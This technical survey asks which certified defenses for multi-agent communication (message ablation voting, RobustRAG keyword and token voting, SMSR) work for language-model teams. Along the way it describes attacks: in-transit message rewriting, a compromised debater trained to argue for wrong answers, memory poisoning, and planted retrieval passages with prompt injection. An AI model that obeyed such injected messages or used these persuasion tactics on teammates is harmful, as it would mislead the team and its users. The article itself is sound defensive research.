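# Which robust-communication defenses from multi-agent reinforcement learning transfer to natural-language messages

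## Messages, attackers and guarantees: from vectors to text

Robust communication in multi-agent systems is the problem of keeping a team working when some of the messages its members exchange are false. Many of the defenses come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act together, often for a shared reward. These agents usually send each other lists of numbers. More recently, developers have built teams of agents from large language models, which mostly write to each other in ordinary sentences. Whether a guarantee proved for numerical messages also holds for sentences depends on what the proof assumed about the message, the attacker and the output.

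Agents communicate because none of them sees the whole situation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the standard model as three functions in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*. Agent i turns its observation o_i and memory h_i into a message, m_i = f_i(o_i, h_i). A receiver merges incoming messages into one summary, c_i = g_i({m_j}). It then picks an action from its own observation and that summary, a_i ~ π_i(o_i, c_i). The early system CommNet uses a plain average for g, while the later TarMAC learns weights so that some messages count for more than others. Both systems learn messages and actions together, so messages take on whatever meanings help the team earn reward.

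Suppose a drone steers toward the average of the positions its four teammates report. They report 9, 10, 10 and 11 kilometers along an east-west line, so the drone heads for 10. If someone changes the 11 to 411, the average jumps to 110. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) uses a victim that averages GPS coordinates this way to show how an attacker can learn to send extreme values.

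A language-model team might instead hold a debate. Four models each answer an exam question alone. Each then reads the others' answers and arguments, pasted into its prompt, and may revise its own. After a few rounds, a majority vote settles the result. On a biology question, one message might explain that the energy electrons give up goes into making ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. The three functions still fit, with f as a model writing, g as pasting texts together and π as a model answering. But nobody can average that explanation with three others, and its meaning comes from general training on text rather than from this team's reward. Chen and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to August 2024, think this makes it hard to reason formally about whether a message is sufficient or reliable. They list the lack of guarantees among the limits of language-model communication.

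The type of agent does not fully determine the type of message. Some reinforcement-learning agents send discrete symbols, and *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys language-model teams that pass internal vectors to each other instead of text. The older guarantees may need much less adaptation for those teams.

### Two attackers

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, built an attack that alters messages in transit and leaves the agents untouched. A separate language model reads the messages teammates send to one victim, judges how well its own earlier instructions worked, and writes new ones. In their example, a teammate correctly explains a point about electrons and ATP, but the attacker tells the victim that the question is risky and that it should not assist. The attack was tested across two software frameworks and four ways of connecting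 the agents. It succeeded in more than 40% of cases in every setting, and in more than 70% in most settings. The teammate's clean original exists, but the victim may never see it, and the replacement need not resemble it.

The other attacker is a compromised agent, a team member whose messages the attacker writes or controls. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play this role in a debate. The model has access to the other agents' standing instructions but not to their internals, so it can influence them only through its messages. The researchers assign it a wrong answer in advance, and it writes only the argument for that answer. A defender therefore has no honest original message to recover. With one such insider in the debate, the accuracy of the three benign agents on a set of multiple-choice questions fell from 68.9% to 25.4%.

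Work on vectors tends to blur this difference. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce a typical formula for a malicious sender:

m_adv = (1 − ω) · m_out + ω · δ

Here m_out is the message the agent was going to send, δ is the harmful content, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the attack. The formula includes an honest message even for the malicious member, so a defense can try to recover it. The debate insider has no message that corresponds to m_out, and we can only guess what a benign model in its place would have written.

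Encryption helps against an interceptor but not against a compromised agent. As Sun and colleagues point out, an attacker who hacks an agent can change its messages before they reach the protected channel. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of language-model teams and sorted attackers by starting position: outside content, a user's account, membership of the team, or shared infrastructure such as a message router. A compromised agent fits their member category, and an interceptor is closest to their infrastructure attacker. Someone who controls only a web page is neither, but can still get words into the team through an honest agent that reads the page and repeats it.

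### Two kinds of guarantee

A certificate is a proof that an output keeps a stated property under every attack within a stated limit. The proof needs a limit because an attacker who can rewrite every message at will controls everything the agent hears. The literature limits attackers in two main ways.

A count-based guarantee limits how many messages can be corrupt but not their content. If m is the clean set of messages and m′ the set that arrives, the number of senders j with m′_j ≠ m_j may not exceed C. The Ablated Message Ensemble of Sun and colleagues, which decides by a vote or a median over small subsets of the messages, assumes that C is less than (N − 1)/2 in a team of N. An agent in a team of ten receives nine messages, so at most four may be corrupt, though the proof has further conditions. Under this limit, the report of 411 kilometers counts as one corrupt message, as would a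 report of 12.

A distance-based guarantee may let the attacker alter every message, but only slightly: ‖m′_j − m_j‖_p ≤ ε for all j. The subscript p sets how distance is measured. With p = 2 it is the straight-line distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change in any single coordinate. If ε is 1 kilometer, an attacker who tampers with all four position reports can shift their average by at most 1 kilometer. The false 411 lies far outside this limit, so the guarantee does not cover it. Sun and colleagues object to distance limits because an attacker can replace a word in a sentence, or shift a signal by a few bits, and produce a message that is numerically far from the original without looking suspicious.

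Defenses that assume similar limits on an attacker can differ in whether they prove anything under those limits. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, two methods put no bound on the content of a corrupted message. The Ablated Message Ensemble has a proof, while ADMAC learns a reliability score for each message and has no proof. Two others limit how far a corrupted message can be from the original. CroMAC derives a proof by tracking the range of values that each layer of the network could produce. MA3C has no proof and trains the team against a varied population of attackers, in the hope that the resistance carries over to other attackers.

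A certificate covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot do. But it gives no assurance once the attacker exceeds the limit, and it cannot establish that the limit holds in the field. If five of those nine messages are corrupt, the theorem no longer applies. The protected property is also usually weaker than correctness. For discrete actions, the Ablated Message Ensemble certifies that the agent takes an action it could have taken on benign messages alone. A benign message is one from an agent that no attacker controls. It can still be mistaken, in which case the certified action may be wrong too.

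### Measuring distance between texts

Text has no built-in ε. Counting changed words or letters is one option, but it gives "not" no more weight than any other word. The usual substitute is an embedding, a vector that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Two embeddings u and v have the cosine similarity (u · v) / (‖u‖‖v‖), which depends on the angle between them and not on their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. If both vectors have length 1, the squared straight-line distance between them is exactly twice the cosine distance, so a bound on one converts into a bound on the other. Cosine similarity doesn't measure whether a message is true or dangerous. Ju and colleagues use it to check that a model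 imitating the benign agents writes messages much like theirs.

### Where the two fields stand

Reinforcement learning has many kinds of defenses but few proofs. Liu and colleagues describe message filters, reliability scores, repair of suspicious messages and training against simulated attackers, and researchers judge most of these by rewards or win rates under attack. Research on language-model teams focuses more on attacks than on defenses. Of the 44 works Yang and colleagues found that mainly evaluate security, 42 test an attack or failure, and only 16 of those 42 also test a defense.

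Some defenses for text borrow from older work on Byzantine faults, in which members may behave arbitrarily, including maliciously. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) starts from the problem that an agent cannot tell which messages are trustworthy from the messages alone. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) seeks to certify agreement on natural-language proposals, using a learned judge of meaning to decide which proposals are admissible. Even if such a proof is sound, its practical value can still depend on how accurately the judge interprets the proposals.

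### Four questions to put to a defense

Four questions help to find the point at which a guarantee for vectors stops working for text:

1. Can the defender count the corrupted sources?
2. Is the output something that agents can vote on or put in order?
3. Does the distance track harm?
4. Is there a clean reference message?

Independent sources are easy to count when each is a separate drone with its own radio. Counting them is harder when nine language-model agents share one underlying model or search the same documents, because a single poisoned page can mislead all nine. Their vote would then be unanimous and wrong, even though the attacker controls none of them. Yang and colleagues stress that agreement alone does not establish independent support. They add that a claim such as "safe if fewer than a third are malicious" is incomplete until the system specifies who counts as a member, since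 some teams create new agents while they run. Of the 44 evaluation works, 42 hold membership fixed, so there is little evidence on whether such claims hold when membership changes.

Voting requires options that can match exactly, such as a drone's ten possible moves or the answers to an exam question. Steering angles and speeds are ordered, so agents can take a median instead. Two paragraphs of advice may agree completely but share hardly a sentence, so counting identical texts would find no majority. Many language-model teams do not vote anyway. In two of the four arrangements that He and colleagues tested, another language model reads the whole discussion and decides the answer, and a theorem about vote counts does not apply to that step.

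Even for vectors, the size of a change to a message may not match the harm it causes. A small lie causes only a small error in the drone that averages positions, but a neural network's output can change sharply after a tiny change in its input. Distance-based proofs therefore have to bound the change in the receiver's output as well as the change in the message. With text, the distance between two messages may not even reflect how much their meanings differ. "Give 5 mg" and "give 50 mg" differ by one character, while a harmless paraphrase may change every word. A persuasive false argument can resemble a sound one in topic, tone and vocabulary, and so pass a test of closeness.

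The remaining question, about a clean reference, matters because measuring how far a message has moved requires a clean version to compare it with. When an interceptor alters a message, the clean version still exists, at least in the sender's records. A compromised agent leaves no clean version, so a limit on how far its message has moved from one cannot be applied. Even a benign language model does not supply a unique reference, because it picks its words partly at random. When Ju and colleagues gave the model behind their benign debaters the same context a second time, it chose the same answer option in 78.1% of cases. In the opening round, before the agents had exchanged any messages, the figure was 58.4%.

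## Message ablation with certified voting: Ablated Message Ensemble

Ablated Message Ensemble (AME) has a count-based guarantee, so it needs no clean reference message, which makes it a natural first defense to try on text. Sun and colleagues released it in 2022 and presented it at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, as *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication*.

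The idea comes from image recognition. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) removed most of an image's pixels at random, classified what was left, repeated this many times and took the most common answer. An attacker who alters a few pixels affects only the versions that kept at least one of them. AME does the same with messages, which are far fewer than pixels. Levine and Feizi (2020) note in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* that there are about 4 × 10^73 ways to keep 45 of the 784 pixels in a small picture of a digit, so the image method can only estimate the vote from random draws. Nine messages form only 36 pairs, so an agent can try them all.

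### Training on a few messages, voting over all of them

An agent in a team of N receives N − 1 messages. During training, AME shows it only a random subset of k messages at each step, called a k-sample. The agent chooses an action based on those messages and its own history, and an ordinary learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward, with no attacker involved. The agent learns to act sensibly whichever k messages it receives.

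In use, the agent runs the same policy on every possible k-sample and takes the action that comes up most often:

ã = argmax_a Σ_S 1[π̂(τ, S) = a]

Here π̂ is the trained policy, τ is the agent's history, and S ranges over all k-samples. The bracket equals 1 when the policy picks action a given S, and 0 otherwise. For continuous actions, AME takes a median instead.

### Why counting is enough

Suppose an agent receives nine messages, two of them corrupt, and k is 2. The seven clean messages form 21 pairs. The other 15 pairs are "touched", meaning they contain at least one corrupted message. Even if the attacker fully controls the action produced by every touched pair, it gets only 15 votes, so an action with 16 votes must have at least one vote from a clean pair.

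Sun and colleagues state this for any team size. If C messages are corrupt, the number of votes for the winning action, u_max, has to satisfy

u_max > (N − 1 choose k) − (N − 1 − C choose k)

The right-hand side is the number of touched k-samples. The theorem also uses a benign action set, which contains every action that the policy would pick from some k-sample of benign messages. When the inequality holds, the winning action belongs to that set. The proof uses only the counting argument above. It requires no message comparison, distance measure or plausibility check, so it applies to both vectors and text.

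The agent can check the inequality at runtime using a value for C and a tally of its own votes, without identifying which messages are corrupt. If the inequality fails, AME still acts, but without a certificate for that step.

Sun and colleagues define the benign action set from the messages as they were before the attack, which assumes that every corrupted message has an honest original. The proof doesn't need this assumption, because the clean k-sample it relies on contains only unaltered messages. The theorem therefore also covers a compromised agent that never had an honest message to send.

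To choose k, Sun and colleagues recommend the largest value for which more than half of the possible k-message samples contain no corrupted messages. With nine messages, two of them corrupted, k = 2 qualifies because 21 of the 36 pairs are clean, but k = 3 does not because only 35 of the 84 triples are. A larger k gives the policy more information for each decision, but each corrupted message also enters a larger share of the decisions.

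For tasks with many steps, they show that if both conditions hold at every step, the total reward under attack is at least the lowest total the policy could earn from random k-samples without an attacker. They suggest estimating this minimum from training runs, but a finite number of runs can miss the worst case, so the estimate may be too high.

### What happened in the experiments

Sun and colleagues compared AME, with k = 2, to a policy with no defense and to one trained against learned attackers. Some test attacks followed fixed rules. Others came from an adaptive attacker that learned, through reinforcement learning, to send messages that reduced the victim's reward.

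In the game FoodCollector, nine agents search a flat field for food of their own color and try to avoid poison. An agent that spots a teammate's food sends that teammate eight numbers, which give the sender's location and the food's relative position. In the discrete version, each agent moves in one of eight directions or stays put. An agent's eight incoming messages form 28 pairs. If two senders are attackers, 13 of those pairs include a message from at least one of them, so a move needs at least 14 votes to be certified.

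With one or two attackers, AME earned about as much reward as it did with none. The other two policies lost reward sharply, and under strong adaptive attacks they sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages. The guarantee does not cover three attackers, who touch 18 of the 28 pairs and could in principle outvote the ten clean pairs even if those were unanimous. AME still did better than both alternatives in that case. Sun and colleagues explain that the proof assumes the worst case, in which attackers dictate the outcome of every pair they touch, while real attackers know less and control less.

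The second environment, InventoryManager, has ten distributors who stock three products for 300 buyers and tell each other what demand they have seen. The attackers shuffled the demand figures, inverted them or learned what to report. The results followed the same pattern, including with three attackers. But restocking amounts are continuous, so this experiment tests the median and is not evidence for the vote.

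The third task uses handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Nine agents each see a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, move around the image for five steps and exchange messages whose meaning they have learned. At the end they pool their predictions. Learned attackers badly misled the undefended team, while AME stayed accurate. AME also stayed accurate against random messages, even when six of the eight messages an agent received were corrupt. Only one of the 28 pairs of messages was then clean, so the theorem does not explain this result. Random messages probably do little damage to a vote because they don't all push toward the same wrong action.

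These results show performance under the attacks that Sun and colleagues tried. The researchers didn't require the winning action to pass the vote threshold during these tests, so a high reward doesn't show that every action was certified.

*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which introduces the competing defense ADMAC, reports a less favorable result. On three tasks with teams of five, AME gave some robustness but performed badly even when nobody attacked. Yu, Qiu and colleagues attribute this to AME's use of a consensus of all messages, which keeps an agent from using information that only one teammate has. One of the tasks, Treasure Hunt, depends on such information because each agent knows where its own treasure is but cannot collect it and has to tell the others.

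In the example with nine messages, any single message appears in 8 of the 36 pairs. This limits the influence of an attacker, but also that of an honest agent who knows a fact nobody else knows. If the other 28 pairs favor a different action, the honest agent is outvoted. Sun and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem, as reward without attacks fell when they made k smaller. They expect benign messages to overlap, and AME is a poor choice when the messages don't, as in a team of language models where one has read the contract and another the lab report.

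### A language-model agent with four fixed answers

Suppose ten language models are working on a multiple-choice question with answers A to D, and one of them must choose a letter after receiving nine messages from teammates. To apply AME, that model builds 36 prompts, one for each pair of messages. Each prompt contains the question, the model's own notes, the two messages and an instruction to answer with one letter. The model then counts the letters given in response.

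Two compromised teammates can write anything, including a false proof, an invented quotation, or an order to disregard all other text, but none of it appears in the 21 prompts built from clean pairs. The 16-vote threshold and the certification proof carry over to natural language unchanged, and the defense requires no embedding or similarity measure.

The prompts must be kept separate, however. Each call must start fresh, with no shared memory and no summary of all nine messages. The order of the two messages may depend only on those two. The agent's notes must contain nothing from the compromised teammates, which rules out an agent that has already taken in their arguments in an earlier round of debate. A reply that isn't one of the four letters can count for none of them.

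The theorem also treats the policy as a function that gives one action for one k-sample. If a language model picks its answer partly at random, then almost any letter has some chance of coming out of a clean prompt, and the set of answers it *could* give on benign messages may contain all four. An answer with 16 votes still has at least one actual vote from a clean pair, but that vote may have been a fluke. Deterministic decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, restores the original meaning. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

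AME then needs one model call for each k-sample. For the small networks in FoodCollector, 28 passes take little compute. In a team of ten language-model agents, an agent that samples messages in pairs needs 36 calls per decision, and these calls repeat the question 36 times and each message eight times. If all ten agents decide this way, one round takes 360 calls. In a team of twenty, each agent needs 171 calls for pairs or 969 for triples.

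Several measures would reduce the computation. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), which votes over reduced versions of a single model's prompt, computes the shared part once and reuses it for every version. *EMS* (2026) collects agents' votes one at a time and stops when the majority is settled. AME could stop even sooner, once any answer has 16 votes, and keep its certificate, because the proof applies to any answer with that many votes. However, it might then return an answer that would have lost the full count by 16 votes to 20.

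Sun and colleagues offer a version that draws only some of the k-samples at random, so the guarantee holds with a certain probability. If the agent draws 10 of the 36 pairs and eight of them lead to the same answer, their formula gives a probability of about 99.4% that a clean pair supports that answer, provided the attacker doesn't know the draw in advance. This may be good enough for one exam question, but over a task of 200 steps with fresh draws each time, the chance that the guarantee never fails would be only about 32%. In FoodCollector, even a single random pair earned much more under attack than the undefended policy did, but 13 of the 28 pairs were affected by the attack, so using one pair hardly provides a guarantee.

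A language-model version also needs a model that can work from k-samples, which is harder to supply. AME trains its policy on them, while a developer would normally use a language model without further training. Whether such a model answers well from two messages out of nine has to be tested, and depends on how much the messages overlap.

No published system appears to apply AME itself to text messages between language-model agents. The closest defense is *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), which is designed for an agent that keeps notes from earlier sessions. An attacker with normal user access may get false notes into the agent's memory. SMSR retrieves the 20 most relevant notes, draws five of them at random and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times. A second model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label decides which answer the user gets.

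If one of the 20 notes is false, each draw includes it with probability 1/4. The chance that at least three of the five draws include it is 10.4%, which is Sharma's certified upper bound on the attack's success rate. In 450 trials the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with more than 90% without the sampling. The bound weakens quickly, to 40.2% for two false notes and 68.4% for three. The proof also has a small gap, because it assumes that a malicious answer needs three of the five votes. The algorithm takes the most common of three labels, so a malicious answer could win with two votes if a 2–2–1 split is resolved in its favor.

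Sharma used the language models without retraining, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The study ran 80 trials on ordinary questions across four configurations, so if they were evenly divided, the drop amounts to one question. The labeling step is a larger obstacle to real use. Each test scenario specified the correct and malicious answers beforehand, and a deployed system that could tell them apart would have little need for a vote. Questions with four fixed answers avoid this problem because a program can count the letters chosen. SMSR also covers only stored notes, and Sharma leaves pipelines of several agents to future work.

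Other systems for language-model teams share part of AME's approach. *MIRROR* (2026) sends copies of a message by several routes and accepts the version that enough routes agree on. This stops an interceptor who controls a minority of the routes, but does not protect against a compromised sender. STAR, the system in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026), excludes the agents it has identified as malicious, then takes a majority vote over fixed options. The reliability of its vote depends on how accurately it identifies those agents, which AME does not need to do.

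### From clean support to a correct answer

A certified answer can be wrong even when most clean pairs lead to the correct one. Suppose A is correct, and of the 21 clean pairs, 15 lead the model to A, five to C and one to D. If the attackers steer all 15 touched pairs to D, then D has 16 votes, A has 15 and C has five. D wins, passes the threshold and receives a valid certificate, although 20 of the 21 clean pairs led to other answers.

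This may be tolerable for a drone, since going north and going northeast may both lead to the food. Sun and colleagues regard the actions in the benign set as good because a well-trained policy would probably take them without an attack. But an exam question has one right answer, and a single unlucky pair of honest messages is enough to put a wrong answer into the benign set. This weakness comes from the task, so it would be the same if the messages were vectors.

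A stronger condition guarantees that the attack doesn't change the winner. Levine and Feizi (2020) prove it for images in which the attacker can alter one square patch. Each vote the attack touches can shrink the lead by at most two, by moving from the leader to the runner-up. If the attack touches T votes, a lead of more than 2T is therefore safe. A lead of exactly 2T is safe only if the tie-breaking rule favors the leader.

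With nine messages, two of them corrupt, and k = 1, two votes are touched, so a lead of five, such as 7 to 2, is safe. With k = 2, 15 of the 36 votes are touched and the lead must exceed 30, so 34 to 2 passes but 32 to 4 does not. The next table gives both thresholds for nine messages.

| Messages per sample (k) | Corrupted messages | All k-samples | Clean | Touched | Votes needed for clean support | Lead needed to fix the winner |
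|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 28 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 36 | 21 | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| 2 | 3 | 36 | 15 | 21 | 22 | impossible |

This condition is usually applied to votes on clean messages, to determine what an attacker could change. An agent under attack has no clean count, but it can apply the condition to the votes it receives. If the winner leads by more than 2T, then no other wording of any two of the nine messages would have changed the result. This holds even if those two messages came from compromised agents, whatever the agents would have written if they were honest. The guarantee requires deterministic decoding, or at least the same random choices for each k-sample, because otherwise the clean votes could change as well.

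Pairs do worse here than you would expect from the numbers alone. Suppose there are nine honest messages, seven supporting A and two supporting B. With k = 1, and a model that follows the message in front of it, A wins 7 to 2 and the result is safe. With k = 2, 21 pairs agree on A, one agrees on B and 14 are mixed. A is safe only if its lead exceeds 30, which requires the model to side with A in at least 13 of the mixed pairs. Suppose it sides with A in half of them, and attackers then take over two of A's supporters. A gets 15 votes from the clean pairs and B gets 6. The 15 pairs that include an attacker's message all go to B, so B wins 21 to 15 and also passes the weaker test for clean support. With single messages, A would still have won 5 to 4 after the same attack.

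So for fixed answers there is a good case for k = 1, where the model runs on each message separately. But if every teammate's message ends with an answer letter, much of the method is redundant, because the agent can count the letters directly, with the same limit on the attackers' influence and no extra model calls. Separate runs are worthwhile when the messages contain evidence but no answer, or when the agent's own knowledge may help it reject a bad argument. Larger samples are useful when no single message is enough to answer from, but that is also when the certificate is hardest to obtain.

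Even when no attacker can overturn the leading answer, that answer may be wrong. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a large majority is almost surely right if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that language models often violate the independence assumption. They share training data, see similar prompts and influence each other, so many of them can make the same mistake through similar reasoning. In AME, the same model also reads all 36 pairs, so if it misunderstands the question, it may repeat the error on every pair.

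A certificate of correctness needs an assumption about the honest sources. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) consider agents that carry out transactions such as paying an invoice. Their system reads each source separately, much like AME with k = 1, and extracts a value such as the payee's name. They assume that honest sources report the true value and that the model extracts it correctly. If at most C of N independent sources are corrupt and N is greater than 2C, then a value on which at least N − C sources agree must be true. With nine sources and up to two corrupt, seven must agree. When too few sources agree, the system abstains and passes the decision to a human. An agent answering a question could also abstain, but a drone in flight has to act at every step.

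It is reasonable to assume that a company register is truthful, but much less so for a language model's opinion on a biology question. Sources can also fail to be independent. Pandey and colleagues count two records as one source if an attacker could forge both by breaking into the same place. They estimated how many independent authorities supported the listing of each of 70,966 sanctioned people and organizations. Tolerating even one corrupt source requires three independent sources. About 15% of the listings had at least three, and roughly three-quarters depended on a single authority.

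## Certified voting when the output is free text: RobustRAG

AME needs answers that match exactly, and free-text answers rarely do. Asked for the world's highest mountain, some language models may write "Mount Everest" and others "Everest is the highest". Finding a majority requires deciding which strings mean the same thing, and a language model making that decision has to read the attacker's text.

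RobustRAG avoids this problem by voting on words or tokens instead of whole answers. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed it for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question from passages that a search system fetches. An attacker who plants a web page may get a passage into those results. The passage can state a false fact or contain an order to the model (prompt injection). *Certifiably Robust RAG Against Retrieval Corruption*, presented at an AI safety workshop at ICML 2024 and since revised, describes RobustRAG as the first RAG defense with a certificate against planted passages.

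The certificate holds against an attacker who controls at most k′ of the k retrieved passages and knows exactly how the defense works. Most of the experiments use ten passages, one of them corrupted.

### Keeping the passages apart

RobustRAG splits the passages into groups that don't overlap, normally one passage per group. The model answers the question from each group in a separate call, or replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant. A corrupted passage therefore affects only one of the ten responses, whereas in AME a corrupted message affects every subset that includes it.

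For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG then counts the votes for each answer letter. Corrupted passages can't overturn a lead of more than k′ votes among the benign passages, because they can only add votes. For free text, one RobustRAG method counts keywords and another adds up token probabilities.

### Counting keywords

A language-processing tool extracts the nouns, names, numbers, adjectives, adverbs and symbols from each response. Neighboring keywords also form phrases. Each keyword counts only once per response, even if the response repeats it. RobustRAG adds up the counts, drops every keyword below a threshold, sorts the rest alphabetically and asks the model to answer the question from that list alone, without the passages.

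For short answers, the threshold is 3 or 0.2n, whichever is smaller, where n is the number of responses other than "I don't know". Ten such responses give a threshold of 2.

Suppose five of nine benign passages lead to the answer "Mount Everest", three to "Everest is the highest" and one to "K2". A tenth, corrupted passage leads to "Mount Fuji". "Everest" then has eight votes and "Fuji" has one, so "Fuji" drops out. Both wordings of the right answer count toward "Everest" without anyone having to declare them equivalent.

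This shows only that one attack fails. To cover all attacks, the certification procedure takes the nine benign responses and computes what a tenth response could change. One corrupted passage can raise any count by one but cannot lower any.

| Keyword | Count in the nine benign responses | Effect of one corrupted passage |
|---|---|---|
| Everest | 8 | None, the keyword always stays |
| Mount | 5 | None, the keyword always stays |
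| Mount Everest | 5 | None, the keyword always stays |
| high | 3 | None, the keyword always stays |
| K2 | 1 | The attacker decides whether it stays |
| Fuji | 0 | None, the keyword never gets in |

The attacker can only choose between a list with "K2" and a list without it. The procedure runs the model on both lists and scores each answer against a reference answer. The lower score is the certificate. If both answers contain "Everest", no added passage could make RobustRAG get this question wrong. Each further keyword whose inclusion the attacker controls doubles the number of possible lists. At around 15 such keywords, there are too many lists to try, and Xiang and colleagues count the question as uncertified.

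The threshold also has to be higher than the number of corrupted passages, or the attacker's words stay on the list. With one corrupted passage and a threshold of 0.2n, this takes at least five benign responses, which make n = 6 and the threshold 1.2. With only four, the threshold is 1 and "Fuji" stays on the list. The published certification procedure uses only keywords from benign responses, so it needs an extra check for this case.

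Keywords also lose much of a sentence's meaning. The word types that RobustRAG keeps don't include verbs, so "the finance team should approve the invoice" and "the finance team should reject the invoice" yield the same keywords. This matters little when the answer is a name or a date, but agents often write to each other to propose actions, and two proposals may differ only in the verb. Synonyms can also split the votes of models that give the same answer, because "Everest" and its Nepali name, "Sagarmatha", share no keyword.

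### Voting on the next token

Long answers lose the most when reduced to keywords, so RobustRAG's other method votes on each token as the model writes. For each passage, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the question, that passage and the answer so far. RobustRAG then adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. If the leading token's total beats the runner-up's by more than a margin η, RobustRAG appends that token to the answer. Otherwise it appends the token that the model would choose without any passages.

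A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one corrupted passage can change the gap between two tokens by at most 1. The certification procedure computes the gap from the benign passages alone and compares it with η and k′:

- If the gap is larger than η + k′, the answer continues with the leading token whatever the attacker does.
- If the gap is larger than |η − k′| but no larger than η + k′, the attacker may be able to choose between the leading token and the no-passage token.
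- If the gap is no larger than η − k′, the answer always continues with the no-passage token.
- In any other case the attacker may be able to insert a token of its own, and certification fails.

When the attacker can choose between two continuations, the procedure follows both, so the possible answers form a tree. The certificate is the worst score among the finished answers. With η = 4 and one corrupted passage, certification cannot fail outright, but the model falls back on its own memory whenever the passages don't agree strongly.

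Short answers use η = 0, so the gap has to exceed 1 at every step. Differences in wording can again make certification fail even when the passages agree. Suppose all nine benign passages support Everest, but five responses would start with "Mount" and four with "Everest". If the model assigns probability 1 to the first word each time, the totals are 5 and 4, so the gap is exactly 1 and certification fails.

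This method also needs the model's probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues did not run it on GPT-3.5-turbo because it would have taken too many calls to OpenAI's API. A team of agents built on closed commercial models may have the same problem.

### What RobustRAG achieved

The main experiments tested two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B, on 100 questions each from RealtimeQA, its multiple-choice version and Natural Questions, and on 50 short biographies. A short answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. GPT-3.5 scored each biography from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a text that GPT-4 had written from Wikipedia. The results below are for Mistral-7B with ten passages, and the certificates cover one planted passage.

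| Task | Aggregation | Without attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Vote on letters | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Keywords | 71% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Next token | 62% | 37% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 61% | 26% |
| Natural Questions | Next token | 62% | 29% |
| Biographies (score) | Keywords | 64.8 | 46.6 |
| Biographies (score) | Next token, η = 4 | 63.4 | 51.2 |

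For 38% of the short-answer questions in RealtimeQA, no single planted passage can make keyword aggregation fail. Certified accuracy is 88% of clean accuracy when the answers are letters, but only 54% when they are free text. Most of that difference is probably due to the lack of fixed options.

RobustRAG did much better against actual attacks than its certificates guarantee. On short-answer RealtimeQA, prompt injection made the undefended Mistral model give the attacker's answer 66% of the time. Keyword aggregation cut this to 15% and next-token voting to 5%. For Llama2, the rate fell from 97% to 12% and 5%, respectively. Mistral with keyword aggregation answered 72% of the questions correctly under attack, nearly double the certified figure. The attacks repeated a false claim or an instruction many times in one passage, which doesn't help against a method that counts each keyword once.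 An attacker who knew the method would instead look for a wrong answer that already had some support from honest passages, like "K2" in the example.

Undefended Mistral scored 78.4 on biographies, so the defense lowers quality there. A variant with η = 1 recovered much of the lost quality, scoring 71.2, and its certified score was 45.6. That certified score is an estimate, because some biographies had more than a thousand possible versions and the researchers scored a random 100, which can miss the worst one.

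On multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy stayed above 50% with three corrupted passages out of ten. For short answers with keywords, it fell to zero with five corrupted passages. RobustRAG makes ten separate calls but took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as the undefended model, because each call reads only one passage.

### A certificate that needs the answer

Unlike the vote check in AME, RobustRAG's certification cannot happen at run time, because it requires passages known to be benign and a reference answer against which to score every possible response. An agent that had those would not need the defense. A developer can run the certification on test questions before release and learn that 38% of them are safe, but a user can't learn from this whether a new question is safe.

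The counting does support a weaker claim at run time. If the threshold is higher than the number of corrupted passages, every keyword on the final list appears in at least one benign response. This resembles the clean support that AME certifies for an action, but it applies to each word separately. Suppose some benign responses say that Marie Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and others that she won the chemistry prize in 1911. All of those keywords may pass the threshold, and the model could combine them into a chemistry prize in 1903, which no response stated.

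### Comparing whole answers

RobustRAG's successors try to keep more of the text. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines embeddings of the passages instead of counting words. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), who include three of RobustRAG's designers, argue that voting on keywords or tokens discards too much information. Their method, *ReliabilityRAG*, looks for contradictions instead.

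The language model again answers from each document alone. A second model, trained to judge whether one statement contradicts another, then compares every pair of answers. ReliabilityRAG picks the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, so documents that produced "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" can both stay. In a tie, it prefers the documents that the search engine ranked higher. Finally, the language model reads the full text of the chosen documents together.

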